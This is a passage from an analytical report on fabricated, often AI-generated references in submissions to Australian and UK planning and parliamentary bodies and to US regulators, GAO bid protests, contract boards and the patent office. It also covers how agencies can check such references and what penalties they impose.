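Ananda-Rajah argued that the false evidence had led to the cancellation. Bleijie denied this and said he had not considered the group's submissions at all. He said he had relied on his department's advice, which gave weight to local opinion. Of the 142 submissions from local residents, 88% opposed the project. He was also dissatisfied with the developer's plans for its workforce, the environment, decommissioning and consultation. Bleijie had an interest in defending his decision, but nobody has shown that the false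 references affected it.

Even if officials had set aside the group's own submissions, its claims might have remained in the file. The government received 508 submissions on the project, and the group said that 379 people had used a tool on its website to send one. If some of them repeated the Oakey claim, an official would have seen it many times in submissions from different people. Staff who group similar submissions can check a shared reference once and apply the result to every copy.

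### Submissions to Australian parliamentary inquiries

Rainforest Reserves Australia also sent a submission to the Senate committee that later questioned it. The committee was investigating false information about climate and energy and had no power over wind farm permits. ANU's *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* reports that this submission, too, mentioned nonexistent wind farms and cited nonexistent academic articles. When journalists asked the group about the errors, it used AI to help write its 1,500-word reply.

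The committee published a response from Robert Brulle, an American sociologist who studies organised opposition to climate policy. It appears beside the group's submission in Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* (2026) as an "adverse comment response", a reply from someone a submission criticises. Planning bodies could do the same when a submission attributes a disputed finding to a living researcher. The researcher could then correct the record, and later readers would see the correction beside the claim.

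Rainforest Reserves Australia's *Submissions to Government* lists submissions on a state renewable energy plan, a proposed battery and a parliamentary inquiry into nuclear power, and one to an energy regulator. The errors in the group's wind farm and Senate submissions are a good reason to check the references in these too, but they do not show that these submissions contain fabricated sources.

Other groups and individuals have made similar errors. Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026) summarises a Guardian investigation, which found that at least 39 documents submitted to Australian parliamentarians misdescribed research or cited invented sources. Because these documents went to legislators, they are not evidence of what planning offices or regulators receive. The total also combines both faults, so the number with invented sources may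 be lower.

The Guardian's count of 39 is a minimum, though it may be a small share of all submissions. The Senate's climate inquiry alone published 243, according to Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1* (2026). A professor of regulation at the Australian National University warned that parliamentarians might make decisions based on evidence that does not exist. A false source can also spread. If a committee quotes an invented study in its report, a later objector can cite the report, which looks authoritative. An official who checks only that the report exists will not discover the problem. Agencies' own decisions can spread a fabricated source in the same way.

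As well as checking the reference list, staff should look up important events, places and organisations in the body of a submission, especially when it accuses someone of wrongdoing. In 2023, a group of accounting academics apologised to a parliamentary inquiry after their submissions described corporate scandals that Google's Bard chatbot had invented. Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal* reports that one submission falsely blamed the accounting firm KPMG for a "7-Eleven wage theft scandal" and said that several partners had resigned over it.

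The academics were experts in the field and still missed the errors, so references need checking even when the writer is an expert. But the errors don't justify treating AI-assisted submissions as worthless. Richard Pye, the Clerk of the Senate, said in iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* that parliament did not routinely use tools to detect AI text. He hoped a trial of Microsoft's Copilot would lead to a way to flag it, but warned against dismissing AI-assisted submissions out of hand, because AI can help people who would otherwise struggle to write one.

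### Chatbot tags in links

Some submissions contain direct evidence that a chatbot supplied a source. When ChatGPT provides a link, it often adds a short tag naming ChatGPT to the end of the address, which website owners use to count where their visitors come from. Anyone who copies the link usually copies the tag too, so staff can find these links in seconds by searching the text of a whole docket for the tag.

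A ChatGPT tag on a link is firmer evidence than an AI-text detector's score, because anyone can see it and there are few innocent ways for it to get there. But it only shows that the link came from ChatGPT at some point. A resident may have used the chatbot as a search engine, read the article carefully and written every word herself, or she may have copied the link from a neighbour's email.

The tag is also weak evidence that the source is invented, since ChatGPT may have found the page in a web search. The greater risk is that nobody read the page. If a tagged link leads to the right document, staff should check whether the document supports the claim.

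A submission without tags may still be AI-drafted, since tags are easy to delete and many references have no link. An agency that counts tagged submissions each year will get only a minimum figure for chatbot use, and that figure could fall without any drop in use if people learn to remove the tags or OpenAI stops adding them.

### Fabricated references from applicants

The documented planning cases come mainly from objectors. The Moonlight Range references came from a campaign group opposed to the project, and the English examples of padded and inaccurate AI text mostly concern residents opposing new homes. There is no comparable documented case of a developer or its consultant supporting a permit application with fabricated references.

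There are reasons to expect fewer reference errors from applicants than from objectors. A developer usually hires specialists to write its reports on traffic, noise or wildlife, and they put their names and professional standing behind the work. Developers also have more to lose from an error than most objectors do, and objectors usually have no specialist to check their letters.

But the difference may partly reflect whose submissions get checked. A large application can include hundreds of pages of technical appendices, and a reader may reach the reference list only after several hours, if at all. Developers can pay someone to examine the objections to a billion-dollar project, while residents may not have the time or training to examine the developer's reports.

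Paying a professional firm does not guarantee real sources. After AI errors came to light in a 237-page report for the Australian government, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay A$97,587 of the report's A$439,142 cost, the Catalan newspaper Ara reports. The government had commissioned that report, so it was not a permit filing. But consultants also write many of the documents in permit applications, and they work in much the same way, writing long reports to tight deadlines and reusing standard passages.

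Planning officers should check the references in both applications and objections. If they check only the objections, they will find errors only there, and applicants will look more reliable than they may be. Applicants' errors can also do more harm, since an invented study in a flood assessment could help a developer build homes that will flood, while one in an objection might delay a good project.

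Applicants' technical reports often rely on standards, survey methods and official guidance, which change over time. A noise report might cite a real standard that a newer edition has replaced, and a title search would not reveal the problem. Staff also need to confirm that the cited edition was in force when the consultant did the work.

A council could find out whether applicants have the same problem by taking 50 applications from before ChatGPT and 50 recent ones, then checking ten random references from each. The older applications would show how many references consultants garbled without AI. A clear rise in sources that nobody can find would suggest that AI had made the problem worse.

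### How many references to check

Checking every reference is often impractical. Suppose a submission has 40 references, six of them fabricated, and it takes six minutes to confirm that a reference exists and has the right details. A full check would take four hours. If an officer checks ten at random, the chance that all ten are real is

(34/40) × (33/39) × … × (25/31) ≈ 0.15.

The officer therefore has about an 85% chance of finding at least one fabricated reference in an hour.

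| References checked | Time | Chance of finding at least one of the six |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 minutes | 58% |
| 10 | 1 hour | 85% |
| 15 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 95% |
| 20 | 2 hours | 99% |
| 40 | 4 hours | 100% |

The sample has to be random. If the officer checks the first ten references, a sender can put the genuine ones at the top. Checking the ten that look oddest may find more fabricated references, but the officer can't infer much about the other 30 from the result.

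Checking a few references at random works well for submissions with many false ones. Ananda-Rajah said that seven of the 15 references in the wind farm submission were false. If she was right, an official who checked three at random would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one false reference. The three checks would have taken 18 minutes, at six minutes each.

Sampling is much worse at finding a single fabricated reference. If only one of the 40 is fabricated, a sample of ten has a 25% chance of including it. A clean sample doesn't show that the rest of the list is clean. Even with nine fabricated references among the 40, an officer who checked ten would find nothing wrong about 5% of the time.

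For this reason, the officer should always check the references that could change the decision. If four of the 40 are that important, the officer could check those and use the rest of the hour to check six others chosen at random. If the four are all real, the chance of finding at least one of the six fabricated references falls from 85% to about 70%. That is a reasonable trade-off for knowing that the most important sources exist. The officer would still need extra time to read those four sources and check whether they support the claims.

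An officer who finds a fabricated reference has reason to check the remaining 30 or ask the sender for copies of the sources. Suppose one submission in ten has six fabricated references and the rest have none. If staff check the full list only when the sample of ten includes a fabricated reference, they would spend an average of about an hour and a quarter on each submission instead of four hours, but they would miss about 15% of the submissions with fabricated references.

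Checking only a sample of references can save a lot of time in a large inquiry. If each of the 243 submissions to the Senate's climate inquiry had 15 references, checking them all at six minutes each would take about 365 hours, while checking three from each submission would take about 73 hours.

Staff may have other clues about what to check first, including chatbot tags, dead links and the sender's own statement about AI use, which the UK's Planning Inspectorate asks for in its casework. Staff should use these clues in addition to the random sample, not in place of it. Otherwise, people who admit to using AI will face more checks than those who hide it.

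### Automated reference checkers

Software can do much of the searching. A typical reference checker extracts the references from a document, splits each into author, title, journal and year, and looks for a match in one or more large indexes. It then flags any reference it cannot find or whose details differ from the index entry.

Reference-checking tools can wrongly flag a real source if it is missing from the index or if a line break in a scanned document garbles its title. They can also match an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title. For example, the citation that alarmed Cabanac could pass a checker that accepts near matches on title alone. A stricter setting would flag it, along with many real references that contain a typing error.

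Reference checkers are likely to raise many false alarms on planning documents because these cite many sources that scholarly indexes leave out, such as council reports, local surveys and newspaper articles. Suppose the 34 real references in the 40-reference submission consist of 20 journal articles and 14 local documents. If the checker finds 19 of the articles but only four of the local documents, it will flag 11 real references. It will also flag the six fabricated ones, unless it matches any of them to a real paper. Only 6 of its 17 flags, or 35%, would then be fabricated references.

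The checker would still be useful. Staff could look into all 17 flags in 1 hour 42 minutes and find all six fabricated references, while checking a random sample of ten references would find one or two on average. But an agency that rejected the submission on the flags alone would be wrong about most of the flagged references. Such rejections would most affect people who cite local evidence, which is often what a planning officer most needs.

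The available measurements don't show how well such tools would work on planning files. GPTZero's scan of machine-learning papers gives no estimate of how many fabricated citations its software missed. Topaz and colleagues needed manual review even in biomedicine, a field with unusually good indexes. The link-testing tool that Rao and colleagues studied catches dead links, but a working link can lead to an unrelated article, as some on Pangallo's list did.

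Agencies can measure a reference checker's errors themselves. To find false alarms, they can test it on submissions from before ChatGPT, as with AI-text detectors, though staff would have to look into each flag by hand. To find what it misses, they can add invented references to a test copy, including a few that closely resemble real papers, because a test with only obvious fakes would make the tool look better than it is.

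Most of these tools do not check whether a source supports the claim. A language model can help with that if it has the full text, but it can also misread the source or make up a supporting passage. Staff should ask it for the exact passage and then read that passage in the original. The title of Alotaibi's review alone would have been enough to make a reader ask whether the plant was harming the sea or the bloom was harming the plant.

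## Disclosure rules, signatures and penalties

How an official deals with someone who filed a fabricated reference depends partly on the agency's rules. Some agencies have a disclosure rule, which requires filers to say whether they used AI. Others have an accuracy rule, usually tied to a signature or an oath, which makes filers responsible for a document's contents however they wrote it.

### What each kind of rule catches

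Suppose four people object to a new quarry.

| Objector | What they did | Disclosure rule | Accuracy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Used a chatbot, checked every source and declared it | Complies | Complies |
| Evan | Used a chatbot, checked every source and said nothing | Breaks it | Complies |
| Farah | Used a chatbot, declared it, checked nothing and cited an invented study | Complies | Breaks it |
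| Greg | Used no AI and misquoted a real report | Complies | Breaks it |

If disclosure were the only requirement, Evan would be in violation despite his sound objection, while Farah and Greg would be in compliance despite their unsound ones. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a detector's score can't prove that Evan used AI. To enforce an accuracy rule, the official only has to look for Farah's study and read Greg's report.

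An accuracy rule does little until someone finds an error. A declaration of AI use can show staff where to look first, and requiring filers to describe how they checked a draft may prompt some of them to check it. Disclosure can also help with material that misleads without containing a false statement. For example, a summary of 300 letters can be accurate in every line and still leave out the only letter that mentions flooding.

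Neither rule limits volume. Dina could comply with both and send 500 emails.

In *Generative AI for the Energy Law Practitioner*, Elefant (2025) advises energy lawyers to verify AI-generated legal work and disclose AI use in regulatory filings. In the article's own disclosure statement, Elefant names ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, lists their tasks (outlining, drafting some sections and editing) and accepts full responsibility for the citations. The statement does not identify which sections AI helped draft, so a similar one in a permit application would do little to help an official choose what to check.

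### The Planning Inspectorate's declaration

The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals and examines major infrastructure projects, asks people to declare AI use if they have intentionally used it to:

- write text or rewrite much of it
- summarise or analyse material
- make or change pictures or video
- produce anything else that involves more than simple formatting or layout.

The declaration of AI use can be a few sentences in a covering email or in the document itself. It should explain what the person used AI for and how, citing paragraph numbers or appendices if AI helped with only part of the document. If they used AI to generate or alter an image, they should say which parts of the image it affected. They must also describe the checks they made and take responsibility for accuracy.

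The Inspectorate supplies sample wording for disclosures. In the version for members of the public, the writer states that they used AI to draft comments on planning policies and to understand a transport assessment, and that they have checked the response and are responsible for it. The version for planning agents adds that AI did not form the professional judgements and that all quotations are genuine extracts. An inspector can check the quotations by searching the original documents.

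Spellcheckers, grammar suggestions, formatting tools and accessibility functions are exempt. The Inspectorate recognises that people often can't tell when ordinary software has used AI. Members of the public should still declare AI translation. The rule is less clear for a dyslexic resident who asks a chatbot to turn rough notes into a letter, because this could count as either an accessibility function or a substantial rewrite. A short declaration would be safer, though it might draw extra attention to someone who needed the help.

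In a large case, each expert who has used AI must make a separate declaration, because a single statement covering a surveyor, an archaeologist and a planning agent would reveal little about any of their reports. Councils must also declare their AI use. If a council has used AI to summarise residents' comments, it must also send the Inspectorate the originals, since the summary might omit something relevant to the decision. The same applies to an applicant who uses AI to summarise formal consultation responses. Sending the originals is a stronger safeguard than a declaration, because the inspector can read what the summary left out.

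The guidance sets no penalty for a missing declaration. An inspector may ask about AI use and could treat improper use as unreasonable behaviour, for which the inspector can order one party to pay costs that another has wasted. An appellant who forgets to declare that AI drafted an accurate statement has probably not caused anyone to waste money. Under the government's general guidance on costs, awards against ordinary objectors are exceptional, so the risk is mainly to appellants and councils, and most residents face little risk of a penalty for leaving out the declaration.

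### Which filers the US energy regulator's rules reach

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas markets and licenses hydropower, relies on accuracy rules. In July 2022 it proposed a general duty of candour, which would have required any entity communicating with the Commission or certain other bodies, such as grid operators, to give accurate information and leave out nothing material.

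The Commission withdrew the proposal on 20 November 2025 but stressed that it would keep enforcing its existing rules against false statements. McGuireWoods' *FERC Withdraws Duty of Candor NOPR, Warns Entities of Continuing Broad Obligations* lists more than twenty of them. Most apply only to particular companies or kinds of document.

| Who files | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Companies allowed to sell electricity at market rates | Give no false or misleading information and omit nothing material, including when they deal with grid operators |
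| Applicants for gas pipeline certificates | Verify the application under oath and be forthright in it |
| Applicants for hydropower licences | Have a knowledgeable person verify the facts under oath |
| Utilities filing certain rate changes | Have an officer attest that the cost data match the company's books |
| Witnesses before the Commission's judges | Give testimony and evidence under oath |
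| Parties exchanging documents in a proceeding | Correct earlier answers that turn out to be wrong |
| Anyone filing any document | Sign it, which certifies that the contents are true to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief |

A landowner who writes to oppose a pipeline is therefore subject to the signature rule but has no general duty to mention facts that favour the pipeline. The signature also certifies that the signer has read the filing, so a landowner who files a chatbot's letter without reading it breaks the rule. A landowner who reads the letter and honestly believes that a study the chatbot invented is real probably does not break it. This is the main weakness of a rule based on belief, because language models produce believable references.

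The withdrawn duty would have closed some of the gaps, especially for companies that deal with grid operators but don't sell electricity at market rates. If the Commission had applied it to individuals, it could also have made them nervous about writing at all, since few landowners know what a regulator would consider a material omission.

The Commission's enforcement has concentrated on the electricity market. Five of its 11 investigation settlements in fiscal 2025 involved allegedly inaccurate communications to grid operators, and the first two settlements of fiscal 2026 involved allegedly false or misleading statements. Six of these seven cases relied on the rule for companies that sell at market rates. McGuireWoods does not connect any of the seven with AI.

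The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires information from licence holders and applicants to be complete and accurate in all material respects. The Food and Drug Administration can suspend its scientific review of a company's drug applications when untrue statements or similar misconduct cast doubt on the company's data. Its draft guidance on AI, issued in January 2025, covers AI that helps to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI that only helps to write the submission. A drug company that included an invented study in its application would therefore be responsible for the false statement, even if a chatbot had made up the study.

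### Bid protests at the Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a watchdog that works for Congress, has the longest public record of dealing with fabricated references. It hears bid protests, in which companies challenge how federal agencies award contracts. GAO relies on an inherent power, modelled on that of the courts, to dismiss a protest or impose other sanctions when a protester undermines its process, because the rules that courts use to punish lawyers and litigants don't apply there.

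GAO's later decisions cite a warning it issued on 7 May 2025. Raven Investigations & Security Consulting, a small business in Utah, had protested an immigration enforcement contract, but the agency then cancelled the order, which left GAO nothing to decide. *Raven Investigations & Security Consulting, LLC* (2025) still reported that GAO could not find some of the decisions Raven had cited, or Raven's supposed quotations in any GAO decision. When GAO asked for an explanation and copies, Raven's representative, who was not a lawyer, said he had relied partly on AI-assisted tools. GAO imposed no sanction, but it warned Raven and all future parties that they could face one for citing non-existent authority, and that it might also refer lawyers to their bar associations.

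According to Timm's *GAO Warns Protesters of AI Sanctions*, GAO had issued four such warnings by July, all to protesters without lawyers and all in cases it dismissed for other reasons.

Oready, a small business in Las Vegas, was one of the companies GAO warned. It had objected to the terms of several contracts to supply staff to schools under the Bureau of Indian Education, including a rule that bidders name key staff and submit signed commitments from them. On 5 June, GAO noted that three of Oready's citations were fictitious or materially inaccurate, and warned of sanctions. GAO warned Oready again on 13 August, in *Oready, LLC* (2025), after asking about five more citations. Oready blamed manual research by staff who were not lawyers and had no legal database. GAO thought the errors looked like unverified AI output.

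On 25 September, GAO dismissed three other Oready protests as an abuse of its process. Oready had filed them on 20 and 25 June, so it had received one warning by then and not two. In GAO's *Oready, LLC* (2025), the office described three kinds of false citation:

1. Some decisions did not exist. Oready cited *Trailboss Enterprises* and *System Studies & Simulation* under file numbers that GAO had never issued.
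2. Some citations combined two real decisions. Oready cited *JRS Staffing Services* on unstated evaluation criteria. GAO has issued decisions under that name, but the file number belonged to another company's protest about a price below cost.
3. Some real decisions had invented contents. Oready claimed that GAO had upheld a protest about letters of intent in *Kathpal Technologies*. GAO had in fact rejected a protest about past performance, and the decision never mentions letters of intent.

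Someone who looked up only the name or only the file number in a combined citation would find a real decision and might stop there. The *Kathpal* citation would pass any check that did not involve reading the decision.

GAO asked about 15 citations in all. Oready called individual errors typographical or "erroneous" and denied that it had used AI. GAO did not have to settle that question, because it dismissed the protests for Oready's repeated reliance on false citations. To enforce a disclosure rule, GAO would have had to show that Oready was lying about its research. Raven admitted to using AI when GAO asked, but Oready's denial shows that an agency may learn little by asking.

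Washington Technology (2025) counted nine GAO decisions between May and October 2025 that noted fabricated or non-existent material. Only the September *Oready* decision imposed a sanction. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* counts warnings in ten public decisions and points out that GAO publishes only some of its decisions, so there may have been more. It also reports that Oready had filed 15 protests without a lawyer.

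GAO continued to give warnings in 2026. In January, it admonished a company that had apparently relied on AI to challenge a contract for repairing surgical instruments (Lyskawa, *GAO Slams Contractor For Fake Citations In Protest*, 2026). In June, GAO could not find four decisions cited by OS-DB-JV-2, a firm seeking janitorial work worth up to $50 million. The firm apologised and was not sanctioned (Bloomberg Law, *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction*, 2026), but it lost the protest because it had not submitted a required certification.

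GAO's *The JAAW Group, LLC* (31 July 2026) shows in more detail how the office handles a first offence. JAAW claimed that an Army website had rejected its proposal because the site and the written instructions required different file names. Of the five decisions it cited, one did not exist and another was a court case on an unrelated subject. The Army noticed the errors, and GAO told JAAW to respond and provide copies of everything it had cited. JAAW withdrew both citations and promised to verify future ones.

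GAO dismissed the protest anyway, because JAAW's own screenshots showed that the instructions matched and that JAAW had not followed them. JAAW had also misspelled its joint venture's name in two of the file names. GAO warned that both irrelevant and non-existent citations could lead to sanctions in future.

These cases suggest that GAO warns first-time offenders and dismisses protests from those who continue. But Raven, OS-DB-JV-2 and JAAW would have lost or had nothing left to win even with accurate citations, so GAO could be lenient without letting a protest with invented citations proceed. They are weak evidence of how GAO would treat a strong protest that cited several invented decisions.

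GAO has been less patient with false statements of fact. Aim for AdVantage, which was bidding for the same Army work as JAAW, said it had spent two hours trying to upload its proposal before a noon deadline. The Army's logs showed that the company had not tried to recover its locked account until 12:58 p.m. GAO dismissed the protest for abuse of process (*Aim for AdVantage, LLC*, 2026), though the decision records no earlier warning and nobody had raised any question about AI. A company knows when it tried to upload a file, but it may sincerely believe a chatbot that cites a nonexistent case.

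### Contract appeals and altered evidence

Two boards of contract appeals hear disputes between federal agencies and their existing contractors, and both have faced problems like those at GAO. PubKGroup's *Civilian Board of Contract Appeals Releases Its Annual Report* says the civilian board holds parties fully responsible for everything they submit, including any AI-assisted work. The board received 222 new appeals under its main statute in 2025, up 32% from 168, but PubKGroup does not attribute the rise to AI.

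In *Huffman Construction LLC* (2025), the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals noted that a contractor's lawyer had repeatedly cited a decision, *Santa Fe Engineers*, that the board could not find. The citation given was for a different company's appeal. The brief also described the contractor's own letter in the case file as a field service report. Searching legal databases would not have caught this second error, so checkers also need to open the exhibits.

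The most serious recent case involved altered evidence rather than false citations. Venergy Group sought $4.2 million from the Department of Veterans Affairs after a contract ended. During discovery, when the two sides exchange documents, it handed over audited financial statements that someone in the company had altered. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Discovery Fraud Comes at a Price* (2026), that person covered pages of billing information with electronic white boxes and changed figures and commentary. The civilian board found the manipulation intentional and dismissed the claim.

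Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026) reports that the board found the contractor may have used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter the documents, and that the changes would have inflated the claim by more than $1.1 million. AI use is only a possibility, and anyone with ordinary PDF software can place a white box over a page. The dismissal did not depend on whether AI was used, since altering audited accounts is misconduct with any tool.

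A reference checker would not have caught this, because the statements were real documents with changed contents. Agencies can ask the accountant who signed an audit for an original copy, or compare the figures with tax returns and earlier filings. For a large claim, these checks would be a better use of time than asking whether the claimant used AI.

### Matching the penalty to the fault

Smith Anderson's *You Can't Spell Sanction without "A" and "I"* describes sanctions for unchecked AI output that range from admonishments to struck-out briefs, dismissals and disciplinary referrals. These sanctions and the measures available to the Planning Inspectorate and GAO vary from mild to severe.

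| Response | When it makes sense | Example or source |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard the reference | The rest of the document can stand without it | A council deciding a planning application |
| Order an explanation, copies or a correction | The source could matter, or several look wrong | GAO's requests to Raven, Oready and JAAW |
| Give a formal warning | A first offence with no sign of deceit | *Raven* and *JAAW* |
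| Order the filer to pay costs | Another party has spent money on the problem | The Planning Inspectorate's guidance |
| Strike out the brief but keep the case | The document is unreliable but the claim may be sound | Sanctions described by Smith Anderson |
| Dismiss the case | The filer continues after a warning, or invents or alters important facts | *Oready*, *Aim for AdVantage* and *Venergy* |
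| Suspend the right to file | The filer keeps bringing baseless cases | GAO's one-year suspension of Latvian Connection in 2016 |
| Refer for professional discipline | A lawyer or other regulated professional is at fault | GAO's warning to lawyers in *Raven* |
| Refer for prosecution | Evidence suggests a deliberate lie | GAO's reminder of the criminal law in *Aim for AdVantage* |

Not every agency can impose the full range of penalties. An English council has to decide a valid planning application, so it can ignore an invented study or ask for a replacement, but it can't dismiss the application over one bad reference. Professional discipline applies only to members of a profession, though in planning these include many surveyors and architects as well as lawyers.

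The federal false-statement law that GAO mentioned to Aim for AdVantage (18 U.S.C. § 1001) requires prosecutors to prove that a person "knowingly and willfully" made a materially false statement. It normally wouldn't cover someone who carelessly trusted a chatbot, but a person who kept citing a case after an agency had said it didn't exist would find it much harder to claim innocence.

Dismissal is the hardest penalty to justify, because the filer may have a good case despite the bad references. The Bureau of Indian Education twice offered changes in response to Oready's complaints about a similar contract for a school counsellor. An agency may offer changes just to avoid a dispute, so this doesn't prove that Oready was right. But after the September dismissal, GAO never decided whether the staffing rules in the other three contracts were too strict, and those rules could have discouraged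 other bidders too.

Agencies should be even more careful about dismissing submissions that concern public safety. Throwing out a true warning about flooding because it cites an invented paper could harm neighbours who had nothing to do with the objection.

For most first offences, it makes sense to give the filer a short deadline to provide copies of the missing sources or withdraw the citations. A refusal or an implausible explanation gives the agency better grounds for a harsher response. If the filer does it again, the agency can point to its earlier written warning, as GAO did with Oready.

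### People without lawyers

GAO holds people without lawyers to the same standard as everyone else. In the September *Oready* decision, it cited a federal court that rejected a similar plea from a man who represented himself and said he was disabled. Courts often forgive people who represent themselves for clumsy citations, but GAO quoted another ruling that this leniency does not extend to fake ones.

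There is a good argument for a common standard. An invented case wastes the other side's time no matter who files it. Checking that a GAO decision exists takes no legal training, since GAO posts its published decisions online for free. Paid software is not a substitute for checking. Elefant cites a 2024 Stanford study in which commercial AI tools for lawyers produced false information 17% to 33% of the time, though newer tools may do better. Professional training doesn't prevent the problem either, as the lawyer in *Huffman Construction* shows.

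The same standard can still have unequal effects. An agency can refer a careless lawyer for discipline and let the client's claim continue, but a person without a lawyer has no licence to lose, so a serious sanction is more likely to fall on the claim. Some sources are also harder to check than GAO's decisions; a resident may confirm that a scientific article exists but have to pay to read it. A strict approach could also deter the people who gain most from AI help. Elefant hopes these tools will open energy proceedings to small utilities and poorer communities that could never afford to take part.

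An agency can hold every filer to the same standard of accuracy and still vary its response according to the filer's experience. Oready, a business that had filed 15 protests and received a clear warning, had little excuse. Someone appealing a benefits decision for the first time may never have heard that chatbots invent cases. If that person cites an invented case, the agency should explain the problem, ignore the citation and decide the appeal on the person's circumstances.

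## Patent and trade mark filings

Applicants for a US patent and their lawyers must avoid false statements and also tell the patent office about any facts they know that could lead it to refuse the patent. The energy regulator's signature rule doesn't require this disclosure. Patent law is stricter because an examiner usually hears from only one side. The losing party in a bid protest can find an invented citation within weeks, but a competitor may have no reason to study a patent until its owner sues, perhaps ten years after the grant.

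### How an examiner decides

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally until 20 years after filing. At the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), an application usually goes through these steps:

1. The applicant files a description of the invention, often with drawings, and a set of claims, which are numbered sentences defining what the patent would cover.
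2. The office classifies the application by technology, and it waits for an examiner who knows the field.
3. The examiner searches the prior art, meaning earlier patents, articles, products and other public material. The applicant lists any relevant items they know about on a form called an information disclosure statement.
4. The examiner decides whether each claim is new and not obvious, and whether the description would let a skilled person make and use the invention. A letter called an office action gives the reasons for any rejection.
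5. The applicant replies with arguments, evidence or narrower claims.
6. The examiner allows the claims or rejects them again. After a final rejection, the applicant can appeal or pay for continued examination.

AI can help with every document the applicant writes. Suppose Hana has invented a water filter with a ceramic core and a coating of treated clay that removes lead. She has built one version and tested it twice. Her attorney gives Hana's notes to a language model, which makes five mistakes.

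| Part of the file | What the model writes | How it could mislead the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The coating also works on a plastic core, which Hana never tried | Hana seems to have invented a wider range of filters |
| Claims | The patent covers any mineral coating | The examiner may allow a claim to filters that Hana could not make |
| Experimental examples | A second filter removed 98% of the lead, though nobody built it | The figure looks like proof that the coating works unusually well |
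| Summary of earlier inventions | An older patent used untreated clay, when it used the same treated clay | The coating looks new |
| Reply to the examiner | A court decision supports Hana, but it does not exist | The examiner may drop a sound objection |

The invented experiment is probably the hardest to catch. Examiners have no laboratory for repeating Hana's tests, and an invented 98% looks the same as a measured one. US practice allows prophetic examples, which describe experiments nobody has carried out, but the writer should use the present or future tense so that readers don't mistake them for results. A model asked for a convincing example may write it in the past tense.

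The attorney needs to catch made-up test results before filing a patent application. The applicant can delete a false result later, but generally can't add new technical content to the description, such as a real test to replace the made-up one.

### Invalid and unenforceable patents

A false statement can make a patent invalid even if everyone acted honestly. If the older patent really used the same treated clay in the same kind of filter, a court can cancel Hana's claim to it because the invention was not new. The claim to any mineral coating could fail because the description covers only one. Courts judge the validity of each claim separately, so a narrower claim might survive.

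US courts reserve unenforceability, a harsher result, for applicants who deceived the office. It covers every claim in the patent and can spread to related patents. Since the 2011 appeal ruling in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson*, a challenger has normally had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the office would have refused a claim if it had known the truth, and that the applicant specifically intended to deceive it. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that courts rarely make such findings.

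The intent requirement protects someone who carelessly trusted a chatbot, but perhaps only until they learn of the mistake. A court would probably find only carelessness if Hana's attorney never noticed that the 98% figure was invented. A challenger would have a much stronger case if the attorney noticed ten months later, while the examiner was relying on the figure, and said nothing. Hana would be in the worst position if she swore that the test had taken place, because courts treat an unmistakably false sworn statement as material without asking whether it changed the examiner's decision.

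### The April 2024 guidance

The US Patent and Trademark Office explained how its rules apply to AI in guidance that took effect on 11 April 2024 (USPTO, 2024). The guidance does not ban AI drafting or impose a general duty to disclose it, although the office can ask about AI use in a particular case. Much of the guidance concerns the person who signs the filing.

Nearly every document needs a human signature, which the signer must enter personally, so an attorney can't have a secretary or an AI agent enter it. An AI system also can't hold an account on the office's filing system.

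Under 37 CFR 11.18, anyone who files a document with the US Patent and Trademark Office certifies that what they state from their own knowledge is true and that they believe the rest. They also certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into whether evidence supports the facts and law supports the legal arguments. The office states that simply relying on an AI tool's accuracy is not a reasonable inquiry. An applicant who cites a study invented by a chatbot without checking that it exists therefore breaks 11.18, even though their sincere belief in the study would satisfy a rule based only on belief. The office can strike out the document, refer a lawyer for discipline or end the proceedings.

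A second rule, 37 CFR 1.56, imposes the duty of candour, which requires inventors, their lawyers and others substantially involved in the application to disclose everything they know to be material to patentability. Hana's use of AI to tidy up her grammar is not material. Under the guidance, her use of AI could be material if the model, rather than Hana, came up with a version of the filter that she then tried to patent.

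Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, stresses that the duty to disclose comes from the information an AI conversation reveals, not from the use of AI. If a chatbot tells Hana's attorney about the older clay patent, the attorney has to read it and disclose it if it is material. If the chatbot names an article that does not exist, there is nothing to disclose, and listing it would put a false reference in the file.

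AI could also overwhelm examiners with real references. A program can collect 300 documents and fill in the disclosure form within minutes, but the person signing must review each document and remove those that are clearly irrelevant or repeat others. If each review took five minutes, the whole list would take 25 hours. The office warns that submitting the list without removing these documents could count as filing for an improper purpose.

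For trade marks (the names and logos that identify a business's goods), the guidance singles out specimens. A specimen is evidence that a business uses the mark, such as a photograph of a labelled product on sale. An AI-generated picture of a product that nobody sells is false evidence of use.

### Whether the guidance still applies

The guidance appears to remain in effect in late 2026, although one part is out of date. USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* still listed it as current in April 2026. The guidance does not have the force of law, but the rules it is based on do. eCFR's *Signature and certificate for correspondence filed in the Office* shows section 11.18 in effect in July 2026.

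The April 2024 examples on inventorship are outdated. They relied on an earlier notice that told examiners to ask whether a person who used AI had contributed significantly to each claim, a test the office borrowed from disputes between human co-inventors. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026), the office withdrew that notice on 28 November 2025. It now asks whether a person conceived the invention, treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment, and won't question inventorship during examination unless the application names an AI system as an inventor.

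An examiner would therefore probably not ask whether Hana or the model thought of the plastic core. A court still could, because the federal appeals court for patents ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor, and the office's guidance does not bind judges. IPWatchdog warns that changes that make patents easier to get now may give challengers grounds to attack them in later lawsuits. An applicant who knows that no person conceived a claimed feature would be unwise to treat the new policy as permission not to disclose that.

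### Fabricated citations in trade mark disputes

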